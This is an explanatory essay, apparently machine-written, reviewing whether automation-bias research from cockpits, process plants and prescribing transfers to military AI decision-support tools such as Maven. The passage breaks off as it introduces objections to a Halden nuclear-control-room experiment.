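# Do automation-bias findings from aviation and process control transfer to military AI decision support?

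## Automation bias, military decision support and the meaning of transfer

Automation bias means using a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first studied it in simulated cockpits and plant control, and later in medicine. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) noted in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that most work on the subject still came from aviation and process control.

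The idea has since entered military policy. By October 2024, nearly sixty countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which urges states to train users of military AI in order to mitigate automation bias. A May 2025 draft from the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote both texts in *What is Human in Judgment?*, but found little behavioural research on military users. Writers on military AI therefore draw on research from other fields. For example, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a policy brief on missile defence and other cases, cite a review from a medical informatics journal to explain how users' vigilance drops.

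Whether automation-bias findings transfer to military decision support matters in practice because the systems are already in service. The US military uses the Maven Smart System in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO has cleared its own version for exercises and missions, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. If soldiers rely on machines the way students do in laboratory studies, commanders need safeguards against accepting machine advice too readily, but those safeguards could make matters worse if soldiers mostly discount the advice.

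### The basic terms

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following wrong machine advice even though other available evidence contradicts it. A driver makes one when she follows her navigation app into a street despite a sign that says it is closed. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Someone who proofreads a letter by looking only for the spellchecker's underlines will miss "form" typed in place of "from".

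Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than is warranted, so that its failures are noticed late or not at all. Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, described something similar after testing the company's Autopilot in 2016. He had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

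Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting or discounting machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. For example, a commuter might stop using a route planner after one traffic jam, even though its routes are better than hers on most days.

The definition of automation bias describes a way of working, but experimenters mostly count errors, and the two do not always occur together. An analyst who approves every recommendation unread shows the bias even when every recommendation is right. Lyell and colleagues point to experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, so the fault may lie in how people process evidence as well as in how much of it they gather. Counting errors also requires ground truth, the facts researchers use to score the advice, such as whether a building was a military site.

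### What military decision-support systems do

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. Older examples include two air-defence systems, the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, which track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Kahn and colleagues compare their operating modes in the 2024 brief. At the lowest setting, the operator classifies each radar track from its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an identification signal. At the second, the software labels each track friend, unknown or hostile. At the third, it also picks out the threatening tracks but leaves the firing to the operator. At the highest, the system fires by itself unless someone stops it.

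Higher settings mean a higher degree of automation, which is how much of the work the machine does, from gathering information to acting. Decision support does not reach the highest setting. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar boundary. It excludes physical control, such as guiding a missile in its last phase, and covers cases where a human uses an AI system to make a decision.

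Newer tools cover far more than radar tracks. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, is the fullest public description of Maven. The US command for the Middle East used a version that drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user selects one, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it and shows the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. People validate the labels and order the strike, then watch the result in the same interface. Large language models, added more recently, let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and request possible courses of action. The United States used the system to help hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 war with Iran.

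Probasco and colleagues sort the tasks that vendors and governments propose for military decision-support software into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. Human-factors researchers define situation awareness as knowing the current state of a system and its surroundings and where they are heading. A map of friendly and enemy forces directly supports this awareness. Pairing a weapon with a target is a planning task, and forecasting political unrest is a prediction task. Probasco and colleagues urge the most scepticism about prediction because human behaviour follows no well-understood physical law.

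An alarm usually reports that one measured quantity has crossed a limit, and the operator can check the gauge. In Skitka's NASA-funded simulated flight task, described in *Automation*, the students knew that their gauges were always right and that the automated monitor sometimes was not. An analyst looking at a yellow box on a satellite image has no equally reliable check, because the image is what the model has just classified, and other sources may be sparse, stale or the product of enemy deception. An autopilot acts continuously while a person supervises, and its failures tend to show in the movement of the aircraft. A targeting recommendation has no effect until someone approves it, and if it is wrong, the mistake may be discovered only after the strike, if at all.

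Both error types still have clear counterparts in this work. An officer makes a commission error by approving a target nominated as a launcher when the drone video shows farm machinery, and an omission error by overlooking a clinic next to a target because the software did not label it.

### How to measure reliance on a machine

Three measures do most of the work in this field.

- Commission rate = wrong advice followed ÷ wrong advice given.
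- Omission rate = problems missed when the aid failed to flag them ÷ problems the aid failed to flag. It means little until one compares it with how often people miss the same problems with no aid.
- Total error = wrong decisions ÷ all decisions, calculated once with the aid and once without it.

Kahn and colleagues compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with young members of the public on an aircraft-identification task. They reported that the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. For wrong-advice trials alone, they estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% using a statistical model. The 3.9% is not directly comparable with a commission rate from a cockpit study because the denominators differ.

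The no-aid baseline matters just as much for omission errors. Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in simulated cases, each of which contained one genuine prescribing error. Students missed the error in 49.1% of cases without software, 77.8% when the software failed to flag it, and 8.3% when the software gave correct alerts. The faulty aid therefore accounts for 28.7 percentage points of the 77.8% miss rate, and the difficulty of the task accounts for the rest. The baseline for commission errors was low. Students withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of cases without software and in 64.3% when a false alert warned against it.

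Neither rate shows whether the aid is worth having. In an invented example, an analyst classifies 100 vehicles as missile launchers or ordinary trucks, first alone and then with an aid that classifies 90 of them correctly. The aid flags six trucks as launchers and misses four real launchers.

| Vehicles | Analyst's errors without aid | Analyst's errors with aid |
|---|---|---|
| 6 trucks the aid wrongly flags | 1 | 3 |
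| 4 launchers the aid fails to flag | 1 | 3 |
| 90 vehicles the aid gets right | 18 | 4 |
| All 100 | 20 | 10 |

The commission rate is three in six, or 50%. The omission rate is 75%, compared with 25% for the same launchers without the aid. So the aid has caused four errors the analyst would not have made alone, but it has also prevented fourteen, which halves the total number of errors.

In Skitka's study of 80 students, half worked with an automated monitor. Of the six events the monitor failed to announce, these students missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions. Over all 100 events, however, they averaged 88.67 correct responses, compared with 83.68 for the students without the monitor.

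Whether an aid reduces errors overall depends on how often it is wrong. If the invented aid is moved to unfamiliar terrain, where it errs on 40 vehicles in 100, and the analyst relies on it as before, she makes about 27 errors. That is more than she made alone, though her commission and omission rates have not changed. The prescribing experiment gives a rough break-even point. Over equal numbers of cases, the students made 320 prescribing errors of all kinds without software, 132 with correct software and 597 with faulty software, so an aid would have to be right in about 60% of cases before it reduced errors overall. This estimate assumes that people react to advice in the same way however accurate the aid is, which is doubtful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

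Total error also has a weakness, because it counts every mistake equally. Failing to strike a launcher and mistakenly striking a truck with its driver inside add the same amount to the total, but commanders and lawyers would not treat them alike.

### Four claims in one word

A finding transfers from one setting to another when it holds in both. For automation bias, this can mean that the effect exists in the new setting, that it is about as large there, that the same conditions increase or reduce it, or that the same remedies work. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

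The claim that automation bias occurs in military decision support requires the least evidence. One well-run experiment can establish it for a particular task, provided the experiment has military users, known ground truth, and a comparison of performance with and without the aid. Refuting the claim is harder, because a small study that finds no effect may have included too few wrong recommendations to reveal one.

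Claims about the size of the effect also require the same measure with the same denominator, participants who resemble the people who will do the job, and advice that fails about as often as the fielded system's. The last condition is hard to meet because experimenters make their systems fail often so that they have failures to count. In the prescribing study, the software was wrong in half of the cases where it was present. Users might well trust a fielded system more if it erred once in a thousand recommendations, and the laboratory rate of automation bias would then be too low.

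A moderator is a condition, such as workload or expertise, that makes an effect larger or smaller. To learn whether a moderator carries over to a new setting, researchers have to vary it there and see whether the gap between aided and unaided performance changes. Automation bias carried over from aviation to electronic prescribing, but its supposed trigger, multitasking, did not. In a study by Lyell and colleagues, students showed a large effect on a single task, and neither interruptions nor more complex cases made it reliably larger. The researchers report that the prevailing view in human-factors research was that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once.

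Evidence that a remedy works has to come from trials of that remedy. Those trials should count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they follow bad advice, because a warning that makes people doubt a wrong recommendation may also make them doubt right ones. Much current policy depends on remedies working, because the Political Declaration asks for training. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the older experiments that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A government that accepts all the older findings therefore has a reason to doubt its preferred remedy, although training could still reduce the bias without preventing it.

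### Four positions

One view is that the findings transfer because the bias comes from limits of attention that soldiers share with everyone else. Its supporters can cite Parasuraman and Manzey, who report the bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Others expect the bias to weaken in expert work, where people know their system and have their own ways of checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 medical review, partly supports this with a mammography experiment in which experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. A third view is that soldiers distrust machines more than they over-trust them, and at West Point both cadets and civilians did reject correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The opposing view is that combat makes over-reliance worse, because speed and pressure push operators to accept what the machine offers. Kahn and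 colleagues list Jessica Dorsey, Marta Bo and Denise Garcia among the scholars who warn that operators could become passive recipients of the machine's output.

These positions conflict only partly. The dispute about expert work is mainly about how strong the bias is, and experts can be less prone to it and still have it. Distrust and over-reliance can also occur in the same unit, with different operators or on different days, and an average would hide both. The argument about combat concerns moderators, the pressures that are said to make the bias worse. A low rate of commission errors among cadets answering a survey does little to refute that argument unless the experiment also reproduced those pressures.

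## The case for transfer from laboratory and cockpit experiments

The case for transfer rests on a claim about attention. People can attend to only a few things at once, and watching for something that rarely happens is tiring. When a machine usually works, watching it seems to achieve little, and other tasks are more urgent. So people watch the machine less and miss some of its failures. This explanation isn't specific to aviation, so if the claim is right, an analyst who checks a targeting system between messages from headquarters should behave much as a pilot does.

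Research on vigilance supports the point about tiredness. People who watch for rare signals get worse at spotting them as time passes. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues blamed mindlessness, meaning that people withdraw their effort from the task. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested that idea with measures of mental workload and stress in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They concluded that watching takes effort that people cannot sustain. If so, even a motivated military crew on a dangerous mission would be affected, whereas such a crew might largely escape a problem caused only by withdrawn effort.

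### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation makes people monitor badly. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and fixed the faults it detected. Participants were supposed to notice any faults it missed. The routine caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults throughout for some participants, and switched between those two rates every ten minutes for others.

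Participants caught 33% of the automated routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the failures in both conditions. The gauges were therefore easy enough to read, and participants missed failures because they had two other tasks.

The 33% comes from a comparison between two patterns of reliability, so it does not show how many faults the same people would have missed with no routine. The constant condition also included a routine that missed almost half of the faults. People can therefore become less watchful even when a routine performs poorly, and consistent performance may be enough to cause this.

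When automation fails several times in ten minutes, the failures regularly remind people to watch it. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants with all three tasks were less likely to notice the failure than participants who only monitored, and they did worse when it came late in the session than when it came early. A single failure is closer to real use, where the first serious failure may come after a long period without any.

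### Students with a fallible monitor

Skitka's flight task adds a comparison with no automation. The 80 students steered with a joystick, reported points on a map and watched four gauges through eight trials of just over eight minutes each. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with an automated monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3%. It also reports that students with the monitor followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. Both groups faced the same unannounced events, so neither difficulty nor general carelessness explains the extra misses.

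The monitor announced 94% of events, but the students' average estimate was about 81%, and all of them correctly recalled that the gauges were always accurate. This is some evidence against the view that automation bias is simply too much trust. Philosophers still debate the matter, and *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an "overtrust" account alongside one based on mental shortcuts. In Skitka's data, students who agreed more strongly that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors.

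That correlation may have causes other than attention. In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka said that people like to take shortcuts. The article also lists social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, and deference to the computer as an authority. These causes might transfer to the military too, but under different conditions. Deference, for instance, could depend on rank and on who had approved the software, which have little to do with how many tasks an operator is handling.

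The monitor still helped overall. On the 88 events it handled properly, students with the monitor gave 83.03 correct responses and students without it gave 71.85, a gain of about 11. On the 12 events it got wrong, students with the monitor gave about six fewer correct responses than students without it, which left a net gain of about five. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in *Does automation bias decision-making?* that participants without the aid "out-performed" those with it, which is true of the 12 events the monitor got wrong but not of all 100.

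If the students had behaved the same way however often the monitor failed, its benefit would have disappeared at about 20 failures in 100 events. This figure is rough, partly because Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event, even a wrong one, as noticing it. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, the break-even point was about 40 wrong cases in 100. The commission rates in the two studies, however, were almost identical, at 65% and 64%, which is striking for such different tasks. But both samples consisted of students in a simulation, so it would be unwise to assume that 65% applies to people in general.

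### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Results from students in a simulation may not hold for professionals, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During one flight, the warning system falsely signaled an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

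According to Aviation Today, the same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Yet they had just shut it down on the message alone, and many believed they had followed their own rule. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, describes pilots who justified the shutdown by "remembering" several indicators that confirmed the fire, although none had been present. She calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can encourage it, because experienced pilots tend to see what they expect. It is unclear whether the pilots misread the displays, or never looked at them and formed the false memory later.

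The false-fire finding also lacks a baseline, since pilots might have reacted the same way to a colleague shouting "fire". A separate simulator study, also reported by Aviation Today, comes closer to a proper comparison. In that study, 75% of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make pilots more careful by holding them accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord, however, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same association among students and commercial pilots. The association may not be causal, since conscientious people may be more likely both to feel responsible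 and to check. Still, military doctrine relies heavily on the formal responsibility of the person who approves a strike, and these results give some reason to doubt that such responsibility alone makes people check.

Other studies of professionals had similar results. Singh, Molloy and colleagues (1998) gave experienced pilots the same three tasks that the volunteers had performed in 1993 and found the same complacency. Metzger and Parasuraman, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (2005), had controllers handle simulated traffic with and without an aid that warned them of aircraft on conflicting paths. The controllers did better with the aid when it worked, but when it failed to flag a conflict, they were more likely to miss that conflict than when they worked unaided. Eye tracking showed that the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less, which is direct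 evidence of the lapse in attention that most of the other studies infer from the error.

These findings show that professional training does not make people immune to automation bias. They don't show that professionals are as prone to it as students, because the tasks and scoring differed. Researchers have since found that wrong machine advice also worsened performance in simulated battlefield tasks.

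Pilots may be a poor guide to analysts in one respect. Mosier points out that modern cockpit instruments are very reliable, so checking mostly means comparing displays and noticing when they disagree, which she calls a search for coherence. Judging the outside world from uncertain clues is a different skill, and one of her examples is working out where an enemy force is likely to attack. Much target identification requires this second skill, and the other evidence may be too poor to contradict a wrong label. An analyst who approves the target in that case makes no commission error. The harm could be just as great, but better monitoring would do little to prevent it.

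### The attentional model

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey tried to explain all these findings with a single model in the form of a loop.

1. A person develops a tendency to pay less attention to a particular machine. How strong it is depends on the machine (how reliable and consistent it has been, and how much of the work it does) and on the person's character and attitude to technology.
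2. The tendency affects behaviour when something else competes for attention, usually another task. A person with time to spare may check the machine despite trusting it.
3. The person then takes in less of the evidence. Sometimes they do not look at it. At other times they look without properly processing what they see.
4. If the machine is right, nothing bad happens. The person learns that checking was unnecessary and checks less next time.
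5. If the machine is wrong, the lapse leads to an omission or commission error. A failure that the person notices can reduce their trust sharply, and they go back to checking.

The case for transfer depends mostly on the fourth step. Someone who never checks a reliable machine gets nearly the same results as someone who always does, so experience does not teach people to be careful. This fits the review's finding that simple practice does not overcome complacency. It would also apply to an analyst who approves several hundred correct target labels in a row. Adding a colleague does not necessarily help, since a second crew member did not reduce errors in a follow-up experiment with students.

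The second step fits less well. Lyell and colleagues found a large effect among medical students who had only one task, whereas participants in 1993 monitored almost perfectly when they had only one. The effort needed for each check may explain the difference. Reading a gauge takes a moment, but checking a drug interaction means looking it up, which people may skip even when they have nothing else to do. If so, a second task is just one of the things that can make checks harder to do. Target verification often means requesting another image or calling another unit, which would make it more like prescribing than reading a gauge.

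### The aeroplane, the car and the nuclear plant

If automation bias occurs because people fail to look at the evidence, it should shrink when they cannot avoid seeing the evidence. Skitka tested this with written scenarios in three settings, so the experiments are also an early check on whether the bias appears outside aviation.

In the first scenario, 70 students imagined that they were flying an airliner and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. Each student made this choice 18 times, with varying reliabilities and an airport either nearby or far away. Another 69 students decided whether to stop a car that might be overheating, and 61 decided whether to shut down a nuclear reactor.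 Skitka scored each choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges.

The averages were 0.01 for the aeroplane, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor, all effectively zero. In the aeroplane scenario, students followed whichever source was more reliable and had no significant preference when the two were equal. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had failed to consult the gauges before acting, rather than weighing and discounting them.

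The students showed no automation bias in the scenarios, which served as a check across settings. This does not refute the case for transfer, since the students had no competing task and did not have to look for anything, and those are the conditions that are supposed to produce the bias. But the result does narrow what can transfer. An interface that shows a target label next to the evidence against it, with a fair estimate of how reliable each is, might produce little bias even in a busy headquarters. That conclusion rests on students making imaginary choices, though, and the pilots with the false fire were misled even with the relevant displays in front of them.

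Skitka found a different bias in two of the scenarios, a preference for acting over not acting. In the reactor scenario, students tended to follow the computer when it recommended a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and the gauges when they indicated one (−0.38). The preference was stronger when not acting might release radioactivity. In the car scenario, students favoured stopping in a safe neighbourhood, but the preference disappeared when stopping meant getting stuck in a dangerous one.

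This complicates the earlier results, because the monitor in the flight task always recommended an action, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing or doing something else. Some of the students' commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for action, regardless of its source. A system that nominates targets also recommends action, but it is hard to predict whether its users would show the same preference. Striking the wrong building and leaving a real launcher alone can both be disastrous, and the scenarios suggest that people tend to avoid whichever danger is most vivid to them.

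### Whether rare checking is a mistake

The human-factors researcher Neville Moray objected, in *Attention and complacency* (2000, with Toshiyuki Inagaki), that a missed failure does not prove that anyone was monitoring badly. Operators usually have several things to watch and can look at only one at a time. The best strategy is to check each as often as it needs, which for a reliable machine is not very often. Even an operator who does this will miss a failure that happens between two checks. To show complacency, a researcher therefore has to work out how often operators should have checked, and then show that they checked less often.

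Skitka's flight task shows why this objection is serious. A gauge that entered the red zone returned to normal after ten seconds. A student who glanced at it every 20 seconds would miss about half of these events, even if 20 seconds was the best interval given everything else on the screen. The joystick task ran continuously, and the monitor failed to announce an event only six times in about 67 minutes, or once every 11 minutes.

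A simple inequality shows when a check is worthwhile:

p × d × L > c

Checking a machine's output is worthwhile on average when pdL > c, where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, d is the chance that a check reveals the mistake, L is the loss if nobody notices it, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a check takes one minute and reveals nine mistakes out of ten, and an unnoticed mistake wastes 500 minutes of work. Each check then saves an average of 0.45 minutes, less than the minute it takes, so it makes sense to skip it. If the machine is wrong once in 20 cases, a check saves an average of 22.5 minutes and is worth making.

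In a strike, L includes the lives of people in a building hit by mistake, which justifies a lot of checking even when p is tiny. But c can also be large, because a missile launcher may fire or drive away while the analyst is checking. Whether the inequality justifies rare checking in war therefore depends on the case.

One reply to Moray draws on the students' joystick scores. If the students with the monitor had sensibly moved their attention from the gauges to steering, they should have steered better than those without it. They did not steer significantly better, nor did they find the session any easier. The students without the monitor watched the gauges, noticed almost all of the critical events and steered about as well, so the others do not seem to have made good use of whatever attention the monitor saved them.

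Bahner, Hüper and Manzey offered a more direct reply in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and recorded how much of the information needed to verify each diagnosis the participants looked at. Participants checked too little to verify the aid properly, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. Checking all the information needed to verify a diagnosis is the standard Moray asked for, though he could answer that it is too strict because verifying every diagnosis from a good aid may waste time.

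Transfer depends less on whether rare checking is a fault than on whether soldiers would also check rarely. Both accounts predict that they would in ordinary conditions, but they disagree about high stakes. If people ration their attention sensibly, they should check more when mistakes are more serious, and laboratory results would exaggerate the problem in war. If their attention is limited, higher stakes should help only a little. Imposing accountability on the pilots did not change their behaviour, which slightly favours the second account. This is weak evidence, because the engine was simulated and no lives were at risk.

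### Whether complacency explains anything

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic complaint in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), arguing that "complacency" and similar terms replace one label with another. Complacency is offered as the reason a crew missed a warning, but the only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the warning. An explanation like this fits every accident, so it cannot be proved false, and it tends to end an inquiry by blaming the operator.

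Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended several of these concepts in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008), arguing that researchers can measure them separately from the outcomes they are meant to explain. Parasuraman and Manzey argued similarly about complacency, which they said requires that a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less than some standard requires, and performs worse as a result. Each of these conditions can be false while the others are true. Metzger and Parasuraman's eye-tracking study and the plant experiment by Bahner and colleagues both recorded checking directly, so they could have shown that people who missed failures had checked just as much as everyone else.

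That answers the circularity objection for studies that measured attention, but not for those that only counted errors. Eye tracking alone could also never refute the attentional model, because the model allows both for people who do not look at the evidence and for people who look without taking it in. A stricter test would ask participants immediately afterwards what the other evidence had shown. If they could describe the contradiction accurately but had still followed the machine, they would be discounting the evidence, which a lapse of attention does not explain.

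Dekker's complaint also has some force in military cases. After a mistaken strike, an investigator may know that the software was wrong and that an officer approved its recommendation. Automation bias could explain the approval, but equally well, the officer could have checked everything available and found nothing against the target, or had orders to approve within a minute. The experiments cannot show which of these happened.

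### How often laboratory machines fail

Automated aids in laboratory experiments fail far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Skitka's monitor was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100, and the routine in the 1993 experiment missed at least one fault in eight. The reported error rates therefore come from people who had plenty of warning that the aids could fail.

The attentional model implies that people would check a more reliable machine less, so the share of its mistakes that they accept should rise, but the number they accept could still fall. Skitka's students followed about four wrong instructions in every 100 events. Suppose that users of a better system accepted 90% of its wrong advice, but it was wrong only once in 1,000 cases. They would accept about one mistake in every 1,100 cases. A commander who looked only at the commission rate, the share of wrong advice that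 users follow, would think the better system was more dangerous.

That calculation assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, which is doubtful in war. A system may perform well for months on familiar terrain, then make many errors in a new region or after the enemy changes its camouflage. Its users would still have the habits they formed while it was working well. The 1993 result suggests that a steady record makes people slow to notice failures, and Molloy and Parasuraman's study suggests that a late failure is harder to catch than an early one. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show how quickly people recover once a previously reliable machine starts failing repeatedly.

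## The case from nuclear control rooms that laboratory findings weaken in expert work

Pilots and air traffic controllers make automation-bias errors in simulators, so the bias affects at least some experts. It may still be weaker in expert work, or depend on different conditions. The most disputed condition is the degree of automation. Many researchers believe that the more of a task a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, have looked for the effect among professional crews and say they cannot find it.

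Armies that buy targeting software have to choose how much to automate. If the lumberjack effect holds for experts, software that recommends a weapon does more harm when it fails than software that only labels targets, so an army might prefer the labeling software.

### A trade-off found mostly in students

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that guides surgeons during an operation. A more automated version should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but harm their performance more when it fails. The usual explanation is that people lose track of what the software is doing, so when it fails they have to catch up before they can act. Choosing actions themselves may also help people, because it keeps them thinking about the situation.

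The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch. It combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers gave effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by how well people did, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two rankings that runs from −1 to +1. For example, if people do significantly better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, which tie, tau is 0.82. If no difference is significant, the experiment scores zero.

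| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, though the results for workload and situation awareness varied a good deal between experiments. The averages measure how consistently the results point in one direction, not how much worse people perform after a breakdown, so a designer could not use them to weigh the harm from a failure against the everyday benefit.

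The trade-off looked much stronger in six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In those experiments, the correlations were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. This is the evidence for keeping people involved in choosing what to do, but it is weaker than the −0.90 correlation makes it look, because only two of the six experiments appear to have tested a breakdown.

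Fourteen of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four separately. More automation improved routine performance in one, worsened it in another and made no significant difference in two. None recorded a loss of situation awareness. Only the air-traffic study by Metzger and Parasuraman tested a breakdown, and its result was counted as zero because the controllers' worse performance when the aid failed was not statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. They object that the meta-analysis included no warning to designers against applying it to complex work.

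The scoring rule weakens this argument, however, because small experiments rarely produce significant differences and so tend to score zero even when an effect exists. Mica Endsley, an engineer who developed a well-known test of situation awareness, noted that one of the four studies had six participants and another had three in each condition. Both found that people with more automation tended to do worse, as the lumberjack effect predicts. The four studies therefore provide little evidence for or against the effect in skilled work.

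### Three studies with ambiguous results

Jamieson and Skraaning also had their own data. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) presented their new analyses of four older studies, three from the Halden Reactor Project and one from France. The Halden project, an international research programme in Norway, ran a laboratory with full-scope simulators, which reproduce the behaviour of an entire nuclear plant.

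The oldest, from 1998, raised doubts about whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in real work. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check this sorting by counting how often and for how long the plant's automatic devices acted, then subtracting the work operators did by hand. They tried many formulas and found that, depending on the formula, the scenarios could be classified in almost any way. A laboratory researcher can change the automation without changing the task, but in a power plant a change in automation usually changes the task as well.

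Levels of automation have been hard to apply in other industries too. Several airlines gave pilots strict definitions of the levels but dropped them because pilots switch on the autopilot, autothrottle and other functions in many different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, the software architect Clinton Chapman asked whether anyone there found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. The same difficulty would arise with a targeting system that labels objects, ranks weapons and answers questions in ordinary language, since an analyst may use all three functions for one target and only the labels for the next.

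In 2009 the Halden researchers had automation run almost all of a simulated plant. It took the plant from a cold start to 50% power and did basic monitoring, while operators who had never used anything like it stepped in when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning later searched the data for episodes in which a crew had fallen "out of the loop", meaning that it had lost track of the plant and could not take over properly. They looked for unusually poor scores, then checked recordings, interviews and the notes of an expert who had pressed a button whenever a crew seemed lost. They found 17 probable episodes but, after experts had examined these, concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent. The search provides evidence about how professionals perform under heavy automation, but it did not compare them with crews who had less automation.

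The French study, on a simulator owned by the electricity company EDF, did compare degrees of automation in the procedures that operators follow. Participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures when nothing failed. The degree of automation had no significant effect on their workload, situation awareness or performance when something failed. But the participants worked alone, did not have to use the procedure system and were mostly engineers, although a summary table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators. Jamieson and Skraaning also considered an explanation consistent with the lumberjack effect. More automation might do no harm until it passes some threshold, and the French system might have stayed below it.

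### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The main experiment took place at Halden in 2002. Eight crews of licensed operators each worked through four scenarios, one with manual procedures and three with increasing help from a computerised procedure system. Each scenario began with a test of about half an hour on the plant's pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant, and later an automatic reactor shutdown, then brought the relief system into use again. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly or the plant would lose coolant and its temperature would fall too fast. The valves and disturbances differed across the four scenarios.

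Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported that the degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, on how quickly crews responded to the failure, or on a score for how they handled the plant. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, whereas it should fall under the lumberjack effect. The result was borderline significant in an overall comparison of the four conditions (p = 0.05), while a test for a steady rise gave p = 0.01 and accounted for 30% of the variation in situation awareness scores.

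With more automation, the crews handled the failure about as well and seemed to understand the situation better, but they felt that they cooperated less well with the system and had more out-of-the-loop problems. The differences in these self-reports were statistically clearer than the rise in situation awareness.

### Five objections

Wickens, Onnasch, Angelina Sebok and Dietrich Manzey replied within months. They welcomed a study of real operators and conceded that the lack of such studies was an "obvious drawback" of the meta-analysis. But they gave five reasons for thinking this experiment was not a proper test.

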